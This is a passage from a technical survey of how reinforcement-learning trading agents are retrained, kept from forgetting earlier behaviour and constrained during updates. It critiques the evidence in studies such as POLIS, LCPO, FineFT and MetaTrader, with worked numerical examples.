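A long training window gives the agent more data but may mix regimes, while a short one may teach it little but noise. Suppose an owner wants to estimate the average daily profit of a trading signal. Daily profits have a standard deviation of 500 dollars, and the true average changed by 40 dollars 250 trading days ago. If a window covers $n$ days, at least 250, the typical error of the estimate is

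$$\sqrt{\Big(40\,\frac{n-250}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{500^2}{n}}$$

The first term is the error from outdated days and the second is the error from noise. For several choices of data, the errors in dollars are:

| Data | Error from outdated days | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 60 days | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Last 250 days (the latest stable stretch) | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Last 400 days | 15 | 25 | 29 |
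| Last 1,000 days | 30 | 16 | 34 |
| All days, each weighted 0.5% less than the day after it | 11 | 25 | 28 |

Even an owner who knew the exact date of the change would do slightly better by keeping some older data, because it reduces noise more than it adds bias. This reverses when the change is large. If the average had moved by 100 dollars, the error would be 45 dollars with the 400-day window and still 32 dollars with the stable stretch.

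Training on the *latest stable stretch* is most useful after a large change with a clear date, such as a new fee. In noisy markets, Li and colleagues' test may miss a change and return a stretch that is too long. The stretch can also be too short to learn from, as the five weeks of data on pediatric interns may have been.

*Rolling windows* are simpler because they always cover the same length of time. Their length matters so much because of the two-part error. *HARd to Beat* (2024) found that the accuracy of a standard volatility model depends strongly on the length of the window and how often the analyst re-estimates the model. Data from a crisis count fully until they leave the window, then not at all, so the next version of the agent may be trained without any crisis data.

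*Down-weighting* gradually reduces the influence of old data and doesn't require knowing when the change happened. In the table, a day's weight halves about every 138 trading days. After a sudden change, however, old data still dominate for months. A crisis from ten years ago also has almost no weight, even if another one has just begun.

The age of training data is only a rough guide to its relevance. If the agent can observe volatility, and the market still reacts to turbulence as it did ten years ago, data from turbulent days back then is useful for training the agent to handle new ones. Mixing data from different regimes harms the policy mainly when the best action for the same observations differs between regimes and the agent cannot tell which regime it is in.

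### A policy that changes with the date

Retraining fits the agent to past conditions. Liotet and colleagues designed POLIS to prepare the agent for the near future. Its neural network receives only the date and chooses the parameters of a simple trading rule for that day, so the rule can keep changing between retrainings.

To train the network, POLIS estimates what its future choices would earn from the rewards of past ones. The estimated reward on a future day $s$ is

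$$\hat{r}_s = \sum_t \frac{\omega^{T-t}\,\nu(\theta_t \mid s)}{\sum_k \omega^{T-k}\,\nu(\theta_t \mid k)}\; r_t$$

where $T$ is today, $\theta_t$ are the parameters used on past day $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward they earned. The density $\nu(\theta_t \mid s)$ measures how likely the network is to choose those parameters on day $s$. The sums cover the last 500 days. The factor $\omega$ can reduce the weight of old data, but Liotet and colleagues set it to 1, so it had no effect in their tests.

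Suppose the record covers four days, and the parameters used on one of them have densities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 across the four days and 0.5 on the future day. The reward from the day they were used then gets a weight of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.5, twice the 0.25 it would get if all four days were weighted equally. The method assumes that the same trading rule earns similar amounts on nearby days, so an overnight change in fees or market rules would make the estimate unreliable.

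The estimate alone would be a poor training objective. Training could raise it by making profitable parameters unlikely on past dates, since this shrinks the denominator. POLIS therefore adds the network's performance over the past 500 days to the objective, which also discourages catastrophic forgetting. It then subtracts a penalty based on an upper bound on the variance of the estimate:

$$\text{objective} = \text{estimated future reward} + \text{past reward} - \lambda\sqrt{\text{variance bound}}$$

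The bound grows as the parameters planned for the future move further from past ones, so the penalty limits planned policy drift unless the estimated gain is large enough to justify it.

Liotet and colleagues compared POLIS with a policy that ignored the date but retrained just as often, and with three published methods. They chose the settings on EUR/USD prices from 2009 to 2012. From 2013 to 2016, POLIS earned about as much as the date-free policy, and both matched or beat the published methods. From 2017 to 2020, POLIS beat the date-free policy but none of the published methods. Each result comes from three training runs on one price history, so the evidence that using the date helped is weak.

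POLIS was clearly the best method on the artificial series in which each price is 0.9 times the last plus noise. But the factor of 0.9 never changes, and the agent observes the current price, so the best response to a given price doesn't depend on the date. This result therefore doesn't show that POLIS can anticipate changes in market dynamics.

A simulated dam was a better test, because its inflow followed the seasons and the policy could not observe the date. POLIS matched the date-free policy under all three rainfall patterns. Liotet and colleagues count this as a success in avoiding unnecessary change, but one might have expected knowing the date to help here.

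### The case for agents that never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should keep learning for as long as they run. They assume that the real world is too complex for an agent to find the best policy before deployment, or even to represent it. This is easy to accept for markets, where no trading agent can stop learning the way a program that has solved checkers can.

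They add that the world keeps changing after deployment, partly because of the agent's own actions. Markets also change this way. But not every update will improve the policy, because an agent can also learn from noise.

The argument by Behdin and colleagues applies only where the agent still receives a reliable reward signal. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it every few hours using users' responses. Behdin and colleagues report that this approach led to 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

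An owner can measure profit exactly, but it is a very weak signal. Suppose a continual learner updates its estimate of an action's average profit once a day, moving it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If daily noise is 500 dollars, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 115 dollars, compared with an average profit of 32 dollars for the EUR/USD trader. Moving the estimate only a thousandth of the way each day reduces the standard deviation to 11 dollars, but the estimate then takes about 693 trading days, nearly three years, to reflect half of any change in the average.

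Iacovides and colleagues avoid using raw returns as rewards because the noise would make learning unstable. They count a rise in a share's price as good news only if the share beat the market by more than 0.5 percentage points that day. This filtering reduces the noise, but the reward is no longer the owner's profit.

Continual learning also requires the agent to try different actions, which a trader large enough to move prices can do only by placing real orders. Suppose such a trader has the same average profit and volatility as the EUR/USD agent, and takes a random full position on 5 percent of days. It gives up about 400 dollars a year before costs. It can afford that, but it learns very little from the 12 or 13 random trades it makes each year, because their average profit has a standard error of about 140 dollars.

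Behdin and colleagues also argue that the agent itself should decide when and how to update, because a retraining schedule limits it to what people already know. They name stock trading as a domain where outside updates may not be enough. But if the agent changes its policy during the day, people can't approve each version before it trades. They reply that frozen policies are not safe either, since they deteriorate or need human intervention, and recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Their reply is a fair objection to leaving a policy alone indefinitely, but a weaker one to regular retraining, which updates the policy and still lets people test each version.

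Adapting a policy during trading can also increase risk. *Plan Before You Trade* (2026) compared frozen trading policies with versions of the same policies that adapted while in use. On the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index, adaptation increased the maximum drawdown in 12 of 15 combinations of algorithm and test period.

### What Lyft's experiment tested

Lyft provides the strongest evidence from a real marketplace. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds, it matches drivers with riders to maximise total long-term earnings. It then updates its estimates:

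$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip and $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination. Suppose the estimate for a driver in Oakland at 7 am is 225 dollars. A ride pays 45 dollars and ends where the driver can expect another 210. Without discounting, the ride's estimated value is 45 + 210 = 255 dollars, so with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the estimate for Oakland rises to 228. If the driver waits without a ride, the estimate falls slightly. In Miami, the estimates rose above those of the previous week on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels a few days later.

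Lyft used a *switchback* test, which turns the new system on and off for everyone in a region. It could not test the system on only half the drivers, because moving them around the city would also affect the other half. In a simplified example, one system, chosen at random, runs in the first hour, the other runs in the next, and the order is reversed a week later. In the real test, each system had to run for more than four hours at a time because most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft also discarded data from around each switch.

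During the test, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13 percent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 percent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the revenue gain at more than 30 million dollars a year.

The test compared the new system with Lyft's existing matching algorithm, so it measured the combined effect of looking further ahead and learning continuously. To isolate the effect of continual learning, Lyft would have had to compare the system with a copy whose value estimates stayed frozen, say for a week at a time. Azagirre and colleagues mention earlier ride-hailing systems that froze their estimates this way, but their test didn't include one.

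Lyft also had advantages that most traders lack. It handles hundreds of millions of matches a year and receives the fare soon after each decision. Its value function was a simple weighted sum, because engineers considered neural networks too opaque for such a critical system. The EUR/USD trader makes only one decision a day, so a switchback test of it would take far too long. Programs that execute thousands of short orders are much closer to Lyft's situation, so the case for continual learning is stronger for them.

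### Testing a retraining plan without fooling oneself

A retraining plan needs a *walk-forward test*, which simulates how the owner would have used the plan. The agent trains on data up to some date, trades the next stretch of history, then retrains with the newer data and repeats the process. Such tests were uncommon for a long time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (2022) found that about a quarter of the articles it reviewed used a rolling window.

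A walk-forward test can still overfit. If an owner tries four retraining intervals, five window lengths and five random seeds, the best of the 100 versions may look good by luck alone. Each version trains only on past data, but later data influence the choice between versions, so the best version's result is no longer a fair test. POLIS had the same problem when Liotet and colleagues chose its settings on the test years.

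Choosing the best agent at each retraining creates another problem. *DeltaHedge* (2025), an options-trading system, trains several agents on 90 days of data every quarter and deploys the one with the highest Sharpe ratio over a 30-day validation period. If these are trading days, the annualised ratio has a standard error of about 2.9, so the best of three independent agents with no edge would have a ratio of about 2.4 on average. The choice uses only past data, but it is close to random, and each switch between agents may change the policy for no good reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* avoids the choice by averaging the portfolios of five networks trained with different seeds.

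*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) has one of the stricter designs. It trains on 36 months of data, uses the next six months to choose between models and tests on the six months after that. It repeats this 22 times to cover 2014 to 2024, with nine random seeds each time, and deducts trading costs and fees for borrowing shares. That makes 198 runs, but all nine seeds use the same market history. With eleven years of returns, the standard error on a Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.3, and adding seeds does not reduce it.

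Because of the separate validation period, the newest training data are six months old when each test begins and a year old when it ends. If the owner plans to train the live agent on data up to the day before deployment, the test should do the same, for example by retraining on the validation months after choosing the settings. The test should also include the normal approval delay and carry the old version's position over to the new one.

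The choice of assets can also leak information about the future. Wang and Zhang selected large companies with complete records from 2000 to 2020, which excludes those that failed during that period. They acknowledge this bias. For a fair test, researchers would choose from the companies that existed at each date.

A useful study of retraining frequency would compare a frozen agent with copies retrained every 10, 50 and 250 days, using several seeds for each. All versions should trade on the same prices and get the same amount of tuning. The researchers should fix the list of versions in advance, report every result and set aside a final period to examine only once. Even then, detecting a modest advantage could take several years of prices, as it did in the swap test.

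## Adapting without losing earlier behaviour

An update that suits the current market can erase a response that the agent will need when old conditions return. This loss of earlier behaviour when a neural network trains on new data is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The agent still has to adapt enough to keep its policy from becoming outdated.

### Forgetting the short path

In the grid experiment by Hamadanian and colleagues, the agent forgot the short path through the centre while learning to avoid a trap there. The agent loses one point per step, so the short path scores −3 when there is no trap. While the trap is active, the agent loses 10 points for entering the centre, so the best path goes around the centre and scores −5.

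Hamadanian and colleagues then replaced the network with a table that had a separate row for each of the nine squares in each of the two modes. This agent kept the short path because each update changed only the row for the square and mode it had just experienced. In a network, by contrast, the same parameters affect the response in every square and mode.

A trading agent could lose its calm-market behaviour in the same way. Suppose it buys with a probability of 0.60 on calm days, and a crisis lasts for six months while it keeps learning. It rightly learns to buy less on stressed days, but because the same parameters also control its behaviour on calm days, its probability of buying on those days falls to 0.45. This drop barely shows in its profits during the crisis, because there are few calm days. When the calm market returns, the agent has to relearn its old response from noisy profits.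 If the lower buying probability halves an average profit of 32 dollars per trading day and relearning takes a year, the owner loses about 4,000 dollars.

A crisis that follows several calm years may be more dangerous than a calm period that follows a crisis, because the agent may have lost its response to a crisis and would have only days to relearn it.

A network that trains for a long time can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn anything new. In *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO on three increasingly difficult levels of a video game. PPO could solve each level from scratch, but an agent that had learned the first level collapsed on the later ones. Neither refreshing the network with random parameter changes nor allowing larger updates prevented the collapse. They conclude that the updates were large enough but poorly directed.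 An owner therefore can't rely on refreshing the network to restore learning, although this evidence comes from a game with much clearer rewards than a market.

### LCPO: learning now, holding still elsewhere

Hamadanian and colleagues designed Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO) to give a network some of the table's protection. At each update, the agent improves its returns on recent data while keeping its responses in different contexts almost unchanged:

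$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta; B_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\big(\theta_0, \theta;\, W(B_a, B_r)\big) \le c_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the network's current parameters and $\theta$ are the new ones. $B_r$ is the recent batch of experience, and $L$ is the negative of its return plus a term that keeps the agent's actions random enough. $B_a$ is a buffer of older experience, from which $W$ selects observations whose context differs from the recent context. The constraint limits the average KL divergence between the current and new policies on those observations.

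LCPO uses stored observations only to check how much an update would change the policy. It does not learn from old rewards, and it does not train the agent to repeat its old actions, because the agent took some of them while its policy was still poor.

The buffer holds a random sample of everything the agent has seen. Once it is full, each new observation enters with a probability equal to the buffer size divided by the number of observations so far, and replaces a randomly chosen stored one. With a buffer of 500 and 10,000 observations so far, that probability is 5 percent. Every observation is equally likely to be in the buffer, whatever its age, so a market crisis covering 2 percent of the history supplies only about ten of the 500 observations.

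The context test measures how far each stored context lies from the recent ones and keeps those beyond a threshold. LCPO draws a small random batch from the buffer and applies the test, repeating this up to five times. If it still has too few contrasting observations, the update proceeds without the constraint. Some updates may therefore not protect behaviour learned in rare conditions.

Finding the best permitted step exactly would be too slow, so LCPO approximates the objective by a linear function with gradient $v$ and the divergence by a quadratic function with matrix $A$. The best step is then proportional to $-A^{-1}v$. Suppose changing either of two parameters would improve recent returns equally, but $A$ has diagonal entries of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and zeros elsewhere. The step moves the second parameter 100 times as far as the first, because the second has less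 effect on behaviour in other contexts. LCPO then checks the actual divergences and halves the step until the divergence on the old contexts is within its limit and the divergence on the recent batch is within an ordinary trust region.

Because $\theta_0$ is the current policy, not a fixed reference, each limit applies only to a single update, and small changes can still add up. In the grid, LCPO's preference for the short path weakened somewhat over the 12,000 rounds with the trap, but the agent recovered almost immediately when the trap disappeared.

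### How LCPO performed

Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, each under four patterns of changing wind. A sixth task was to reduce delays from slow requests in a computer system, using workloads recorded on a real web cluster in 2018. They compared LCPO with seven methods that also learned while running:

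- A2C and TRPO learn only from fresh experience.
- DDQN and SAC also retrain on stored experience.
- Online EWC penalises changes to parameters that mattered earlier.
- MBPO learns a model of the environment and trains on experience that the model generates.
- MBCD starts a new policy whenever it detects a change.

They also trained "oracle" policies in advance, with unlimited access to all the contexts.

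LCPO had the best average score of the online methods in 13 of the 20 combinations of control task and wind, and tied for best in one. For the hopping robot under the second wind pattern, it scored 142, compared with 93 for the next-best online method and 131 for the best oracle. But it lost under all four patterns in Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target. Under the first pattern, it scored −26.8, while DDQN scored −7.9.

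On one web workload, LCPO had a delay between 1,048 and 1,076, depending on the context threshold, compared with 1,701 for the best other online method and 984 for the best oracle. On the second workload, LCPO's lead over A2C was well within the margin of error. Changing the threshold had little effect, even though the number of stored observations classed as different was 27 times higher at the loosest setting than at the strictest. A buffer of 500 observations worked about as well as one of 200,000.

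Two of the alternatives, MBCD and MBPO, had weaker results. MBCD started anywhere from three to seven policies depending only on the random seed, another sign that change-point detection can be brittle. MBPO trained too much on contexts from early in the run, and giving it a perfect model of the pendulum did not help, so storing old experience doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well.

LCPO requires a context that the agent can observe and that its actions don't affect. For a small trader, volatility or published fees can meet these conditions. But if calm days with and without a large hidden seller look identical to the agent, LCPO can't preserve its behaviour on one kind of day while it adapts to the other. A large trader's own orders may also change the context. Hamadanian and colleagues did not test LCPO in a financial market, where rewards are much noisier than in most of their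 tasks.

### Several policies and a selector

Another way to avoid forgetting is to keep several specialised policies and choose between them. Freezing these policies prevents them from forgetting, but they can become outdated. Most of the difficulty is then in choosing which policy to use.

Switching late is costly. Suppose a crisis policy earns 30 dollars a day more than a calm-market policy during a 60-day crisis and 30 dollars a day less at other times. A selector that reacts 20 days late at both the start and the end earns 1,200 dollars less than one that switches on time. A faster selector would lose less to delay but would switch more often in response to noise. If each switch replaces a whole share portfolio and trading costs 0.1 percent of the amount traded, selling the old shares and buying the new ones costs 0.2 percent of the portfolio. Switching every week would cost about 10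 percent of the portfolio a year.

#### Choosing by recent rewards

Fernández Vicente designed POW-dTS (policy weighting through discounted Thompson sampling) to select among pretrained policies for market makers. Thompson sampling draws a random score for each policy from a distribution based on its past successes and failures, and favours policies with high scores. At set intervals, each policy trades for a fixed number of steps, and the one with the highest reward wins the round.

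In the basic version of the method, the score for policy $i$ comes from a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1:

$$I_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\ \beta + F_i)$$

$S_i$ counts the successes of policy $i$, and $F_i$ counts its failures. After each round, the algorithm multiplies both counts by a discount $\gamma$, so that old results matter less. POW-dTS uses the resulting weights to decide how long each policy trades before the next test. Each policy trades for a block of consecutive steps, because the benefits of its actions may appear only later.

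The discount determines how quickly the selector switches policies. One of Fernández Vicente's experiments used 0.4. With two policies, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, and each result counting as 1, if the first policy keeps winning, its average score approaches 0.625 and the second's approaches 0.375. A single defeat then changes these to 0.475 and 0.525, so the selector favours the second policy. Without discounting, ten straight wins give the first policy an average of 0.92, and the second needs ten wins to match it.

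A low discount suits a market that changes quickly, but it lets one lucky round reverse the ranking of the policies. The tests also cost money because they give time to weaker policies. If the selector tests four policies for 50 steps each in every 1,000 steps, it spends 15 percent of its time on policies other than the best one. The tested policies also trade at different moments, so one may score best only because the market was easier when it traded.

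Fernández Vicente trained agents in a simulated stock market with zero, one, five and seven competing market makers. The study compared POW-dTS with continual learners that limited forgetting by freezing the network's early layers, using elastic weight consolidation (EWC), or mixing old and new experience. Simulation lets researchers repeatedly test a known change in competition, but real competitors can also change their strategies in ways that no policy in the library was trained for.

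#### Choosing by familiarity

*FineFT* (Qin, Cai and colleagues, KDD 2026) chooses a policy by how familiar the market looks. It trains a group of Q-learning agents on cryptocurrency futures. Each experience mainly updates the agent whose prediction was most accurate and its neighbours in the group, which encourages the agents to specialise. The method then divides price history into five market types, from falling to rising, and keeps the most profitable agent for each.

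Each market type has its own *variational autoencoder*, a network trained to compress market indicators and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the quality of the reconstruction gives a familiarity score. The selector averages these scores over a recent window and uses the agent for the market type that fits best. If even the best score is too low, a conservative policy takes over. This policy never opens a position and closes an existing one only if the trade has lost more than 5 percent from its peak.

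The data covered 2022 and 2023, with the last six months for testing. Qin and colleagues allowed leverage of five times the trader's capital and charged 0.02 percent for trading. They compared FineFT with 12 other methods:

| | FineFT: return | FineFT: maximum drawdown | Most profitable other method: return | Same method: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
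| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot (DOT) | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

FineFT had the highest return on only one of the four currencies, bitcoin. Its drawdowns were consistently smaller than those of the most profitable alternatives. Qin and colleagues also say it had the lowest risk on all four currencies, but another method had smaller drawdowns on Polkadot and ether, where it lost 4 to 6 percent.

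The conservative policy controlled trading most of the time, and its share grew as the test moved further from the training data. Much of FineFT's lower risk may therefore come from trading less. The growing share also suggests that the selector goes out of date and needs retraining. The system misses profitable trades if the familiarity threshold is too strict, but a threshold that is too loose lets a specialist trade with leverage in a market unlike its training data, where a 4 percent price move against a full position costs 20 percent of capital. Even a correct warning can leave the trader with a bad position, because the conservative policy does not close it immediately.

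Familiarity also measures only inputs, so Sanderink's proof about input-only monitors applies to this selector too. But relying on recent profits is also dangerous. One of the other 12 methods gave more weight to policies that had recently done well, and it gained 87 percent on BNB and 26 percent on ether but lost 34 percent on bitcoin and 82 percent on Polkadot.

#### Choosing by similar episodes

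*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) uses a language model to select among five reinforcement-learning "experts". The system condenses the last 22 trading days into a list of numbers and finds the three most similar past episodes. It then gives the language model a record of how each expert performed over the five days after each episode. The model picks an expert, which chooses the portfolio.

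To avoid needless switches, the agent replaces its current expert only if another's estimated performance is better by more than a margin $\tau$. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, an estimated advantage greater than $\tau$ means a true advantage greater than $\tau - 2\varepsilon$, so a margin of at least $2\varepsilon$ rules out switches to a worse expert. For example, if estimates of five-day returns can be wrong by one percentage point, the new expert's estimated return must be more than two points higher.

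Asadi and Safabakhsh use this argument to prove that adding an expert cannot reduce expected performance. But the proof requires a limit on the largest error in any market state. They measured an average error of about 11 percent on validation data, and an average doesn't limit the largest error. A margin large enough to cover the worst errors might prevent almost all switching. The proof also leaves out the cost of moving from one portfolio to another.

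They tested the system once in each of three markets, with 30 assets per market. The total returns were:

| | "Best fixed" expert | Expert with best last five days | Language-model selector | Each of the five experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | 68% | 69% | 71% | 54% to 76% |
| US shares | 26% | 33% | 34% | 29% to 38% |
| Currencies | 3.2% | −0.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% to 4.3% |

The last column shows that the best single expert beat the language-model selector in two markets and equalled it in the third, although the selector looks like the best choice in every market in the first three columns. The supposed best fixed expert in those columns earned less on US shares than all five experts, and its return doesn't match any of theirs in any market. An owner could not have known in advance which expert would do best, so a selector that comes close may still be useful, but these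 results don't show that switching beats staying with one good policy.

Choosing by the last five days' results turned a gain into a loss in currencies, possibly because it meant reacting to noise. The choice of language model also had a large effect. With the same records, a smaller model lost 5.4 percent in currencies and returned 24.5 percent on shares instead of 34 percent. The system retrieves only earlier episodes, but a language model's training text may cover later market events, which would make a backtest too favourable.

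#### Switching and policy drift

A switch counts as policy drift if the selector's choice depends on past data that the observation leaves out. FineFT chooses a specialist using a recent window of market data, so if the observation includes this window, the combined policy stays frozen however often it switches. POW-dTS carries its weights from one period to the next, so the same observation can lead to a different action later. This is policy drift, but the agent moves only among policies that its operator has already been able to test.

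A single policy that takes an estimate of the regime as an input can avoid hard switches. Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, trained one market maker on balanced order flow and another on flow that switched between buying and selling pressure. The one trained on balanced flow suffered large drawdowns when the pressure persisted. The other, which also received an estimate of the current pressure, made a profit on average. Both traded in a simulated market, and the profits exclude trading fees.

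### Training for conditions that have not happened

A policy that handles unfamiliar markets well should need less adaptation. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaTrader*, pursue this by training an agent on altered versions of past share prices as well as the real ones. They alter the data in three ways:

- They turn each day's gains into losses for the 10 percent of shares that rose most.
- They reverse the trend over periods of 64 trading days.
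- They keep only every fourth day, which makes price changes more abrupt.

Training has two levels. The agent first makes a trial update on one set of data, real or altered. The algorithm then tests the trial version on other sets and adjusts the original policy to improve those results. An update that only memorises profitable trades in one set will do poorly on the others.

Yuan and colleagues also make the agent's value estimates cautious. For each action, they calculate the reward plus estimated future value under the real next day and its three altered versions, and train the agent on the lowest result:

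$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) = \min_n \Big[\, r\big(s_t, s_{t+1}^{(n)}\big) + \gamma\, V\big(s_{t+1}^{(n)}\big) \Big]$$

This slightly simplifies their equation. If the four results are 120, 40, −30 and 90 dollars, the agent learns from −30. The calculation relies on the small-trader assumption. Afterwards, Yuan and colleagues fine-tune the agent on the most recent year of real data.

The MetaTrader experiments used data up to the end of 2018 for training and data from April 2019 to April 2022 for testing, with trading costs included in the tests. With a frozen policy, MetaTrader returned 144 percent on 88 Chinese shares, compared with 124 percent for the next-best method. On 86 Nasdaq shares, it returned 130 percent, compared with 103 percent for the next-best method and 99 percent for the Nasdaq-100 index.

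Fine-tuning once a year raised these returns to 184 and 158 percent, so an agent trained for unfamiliar conditions still benefited from adaptation. Without the altered data in initial training, the fine-tuned agent returned 166 percent on the Chinese shares instead of 184. Using altered data during fine-tuning as well cut the return to 84 percent. The altered data therefore helped early in training but did harm when the agent needed to learn about current conditions.

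The choice of shares may have inflated these results, as it may have in Wang and Zhang's tests, because the data came from an earlier study that selected shares with nearly complete trading records. In a further test on 587 Chinese shares, MetaTrader returned 52 percent, compared with 15 percent for the index, but it had a larger maximum drawdown, at 37 percent compared with 29 percent.

### What must recur for each method to work

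Protecting old behaviour is worthwhile only if it will be useful again. The methods make different assumptions about what will return:

| Method | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO | Old contexts will return, the agent can recognise them, and they will call for similar actions | It preserves a response that new fees or competitors have made obsolete |
| POW-dTS | One of the stored policies suits the current market and will do so for longer than a round of tests | The market changes again before the selector has adjusted |
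| FineFT | Markets with familiar indicators still behave as they used to | A specialist trades confidently on a relationship that no longer holds |
| Language-model selector | The expert that did best after similar episodes will do best again | Three past episodes are a poor guide to the next five days |
| MetaTrader | Future changes will resemble the artificial ones in important ways | A real crisis combines changes that training never covered |

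LCPO has the strictest requirements for information but the loosest for the form of change, since it needs neither distinct regimes nor a date for each switch. Its constraint applies only to contexts that differ from the current one, so the agent can relearn an obsolete response once the old context returns. The selectors require a suitable specialist to exist already. MetaTrader doesn't require past regimes to return, so it is the most natural choice for new conditions, provided its artificial data are realistic enough.

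The evidence that networks forget is strong, and LCPO's tests measured recovery under controlled changes. But the market backtests report profits and mostly use frozen specialists, so they do not show whether a continual learner would still respond well to a calm market after months of crisis.

The test periods are also short, which makes the Sharpe ratios imprecise. The standard error is about 1.4 over FineFT's six months, 0.8 over the 88 weeks in which Asadi and Safabakhsh ran tests on shares and currencies, and 0.6 over MetaTrader's three years. Comparing methods on the same prices removes some of this noise, but repeating the training, as MetaTrader did ten times, does not, because every run traded through the same three years.

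A backtest can provide more evidence about short trends, which recur many times in six months, than about crises. Suppose a long market history contains four crises, and a selector choosing between two policies picks the better one in all four. Choosing at random would produce the same record one time in 16.

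## Constraining updates and actions

An operator who lets an agent adapt can limit the size of each update, how far the policy moves from an approved version, or the agent's actions and risks. Limiting each update keeps one bad batch of data from ruining the policy, and limiting the distance from the approved version keeps small changes from adding up to a large one. Neither limit prevents an oversized position, because even the approved policy may produce one in untested conditions.

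### Limits on a single update

Trust-region methods use the *advantage* of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. For the trader with $Q$ values of 30, 0 and −40 dollars and a $V$ of 17, buying has an advantage of 13 dollars. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower limit on the expected return $J$ of a new policy:

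$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$L$ estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's advantages, as if both policies visited the same states. The second term allows for the error in that assumption, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. If the advantages are correct, any update that raises the right side above the old policy's return improves the return.

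The allowance is enormous in practice. With a largest advantage of 50 dollars and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is about 2 million dollars. An update with a KL divergence of only 0.0001 would have to raise $L$ by about 200 dollars before the formula guaranteed any gain. The algorithm TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

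Limiting the average divergence across states allows useful steps but gives up the original guarantee. With the limit $\delta$ at 0.01, an update could have a divergence of 1 in one percent of states and zero everywhere else. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee for the average limit, that performance can fall by no more than an amount that depends on $\delta$. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the original bound and notes that it holds for either direction of the KL divergence.

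All of these results compare two policies in the same environment. An update that was certain to help under an exchange's old fees may lose money if the exchange raises its fees the next day.

TRPO also has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler alternative. Its objective is

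$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose the old policy buys with a probability of 0.50, buying has an advantage of 10 dollars, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.60 lifts this term from 10 to 12. Raising it to 0.70 still gives 12, so the update has no reason to go further.

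Training on other observations can still push the probability to 0.70, so clipping does not cap it. Because the clipped term is flat there, this observation contributes no gradient to pull the probability back.

In the PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on policy updates across seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A KL penalty with a coefficient that doubled or halved to keep each update near a target size scored 0.74 at best. Limits on updates make training more stable, but many permitted updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change in the policy.

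### Limits on changes in trades

Since KL divergence ignores the size of trades, Zhang (2025), in *FR-LUX*, adds a penalty on the trades themselves. The method trains a portfolio agent with the objective

$$\max_\theta \sum_z \omega_z\, \mathbb{E}\Big[L^{\text{clip}}_t - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - \lambda_\Delta \big\lVert \Delta w_\theta - \Delta w_{\text{old}} \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

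Here $L^{\text{clip}}_t$ is PPO's clipped term for one step, and $\Delta w$ is the trade, meaning the change in each asset's share of the portfolio. The sum gives equal weight $\omega_z$ to four regimes, which combine high or low volatility with high or low liquidity. The reward already deducts trading costs, including a part that grows with the square of the trade.

The two penalties are sensitive to different changes. For the trader that flipped from fully long to fully short, the KL divergence was only 0.0008, but the squared difference in trades is 4 if both versions start from no position. For the policy with a very narrow spread, the KL divergence was 4.5, but the squared difference is only 0.000009.

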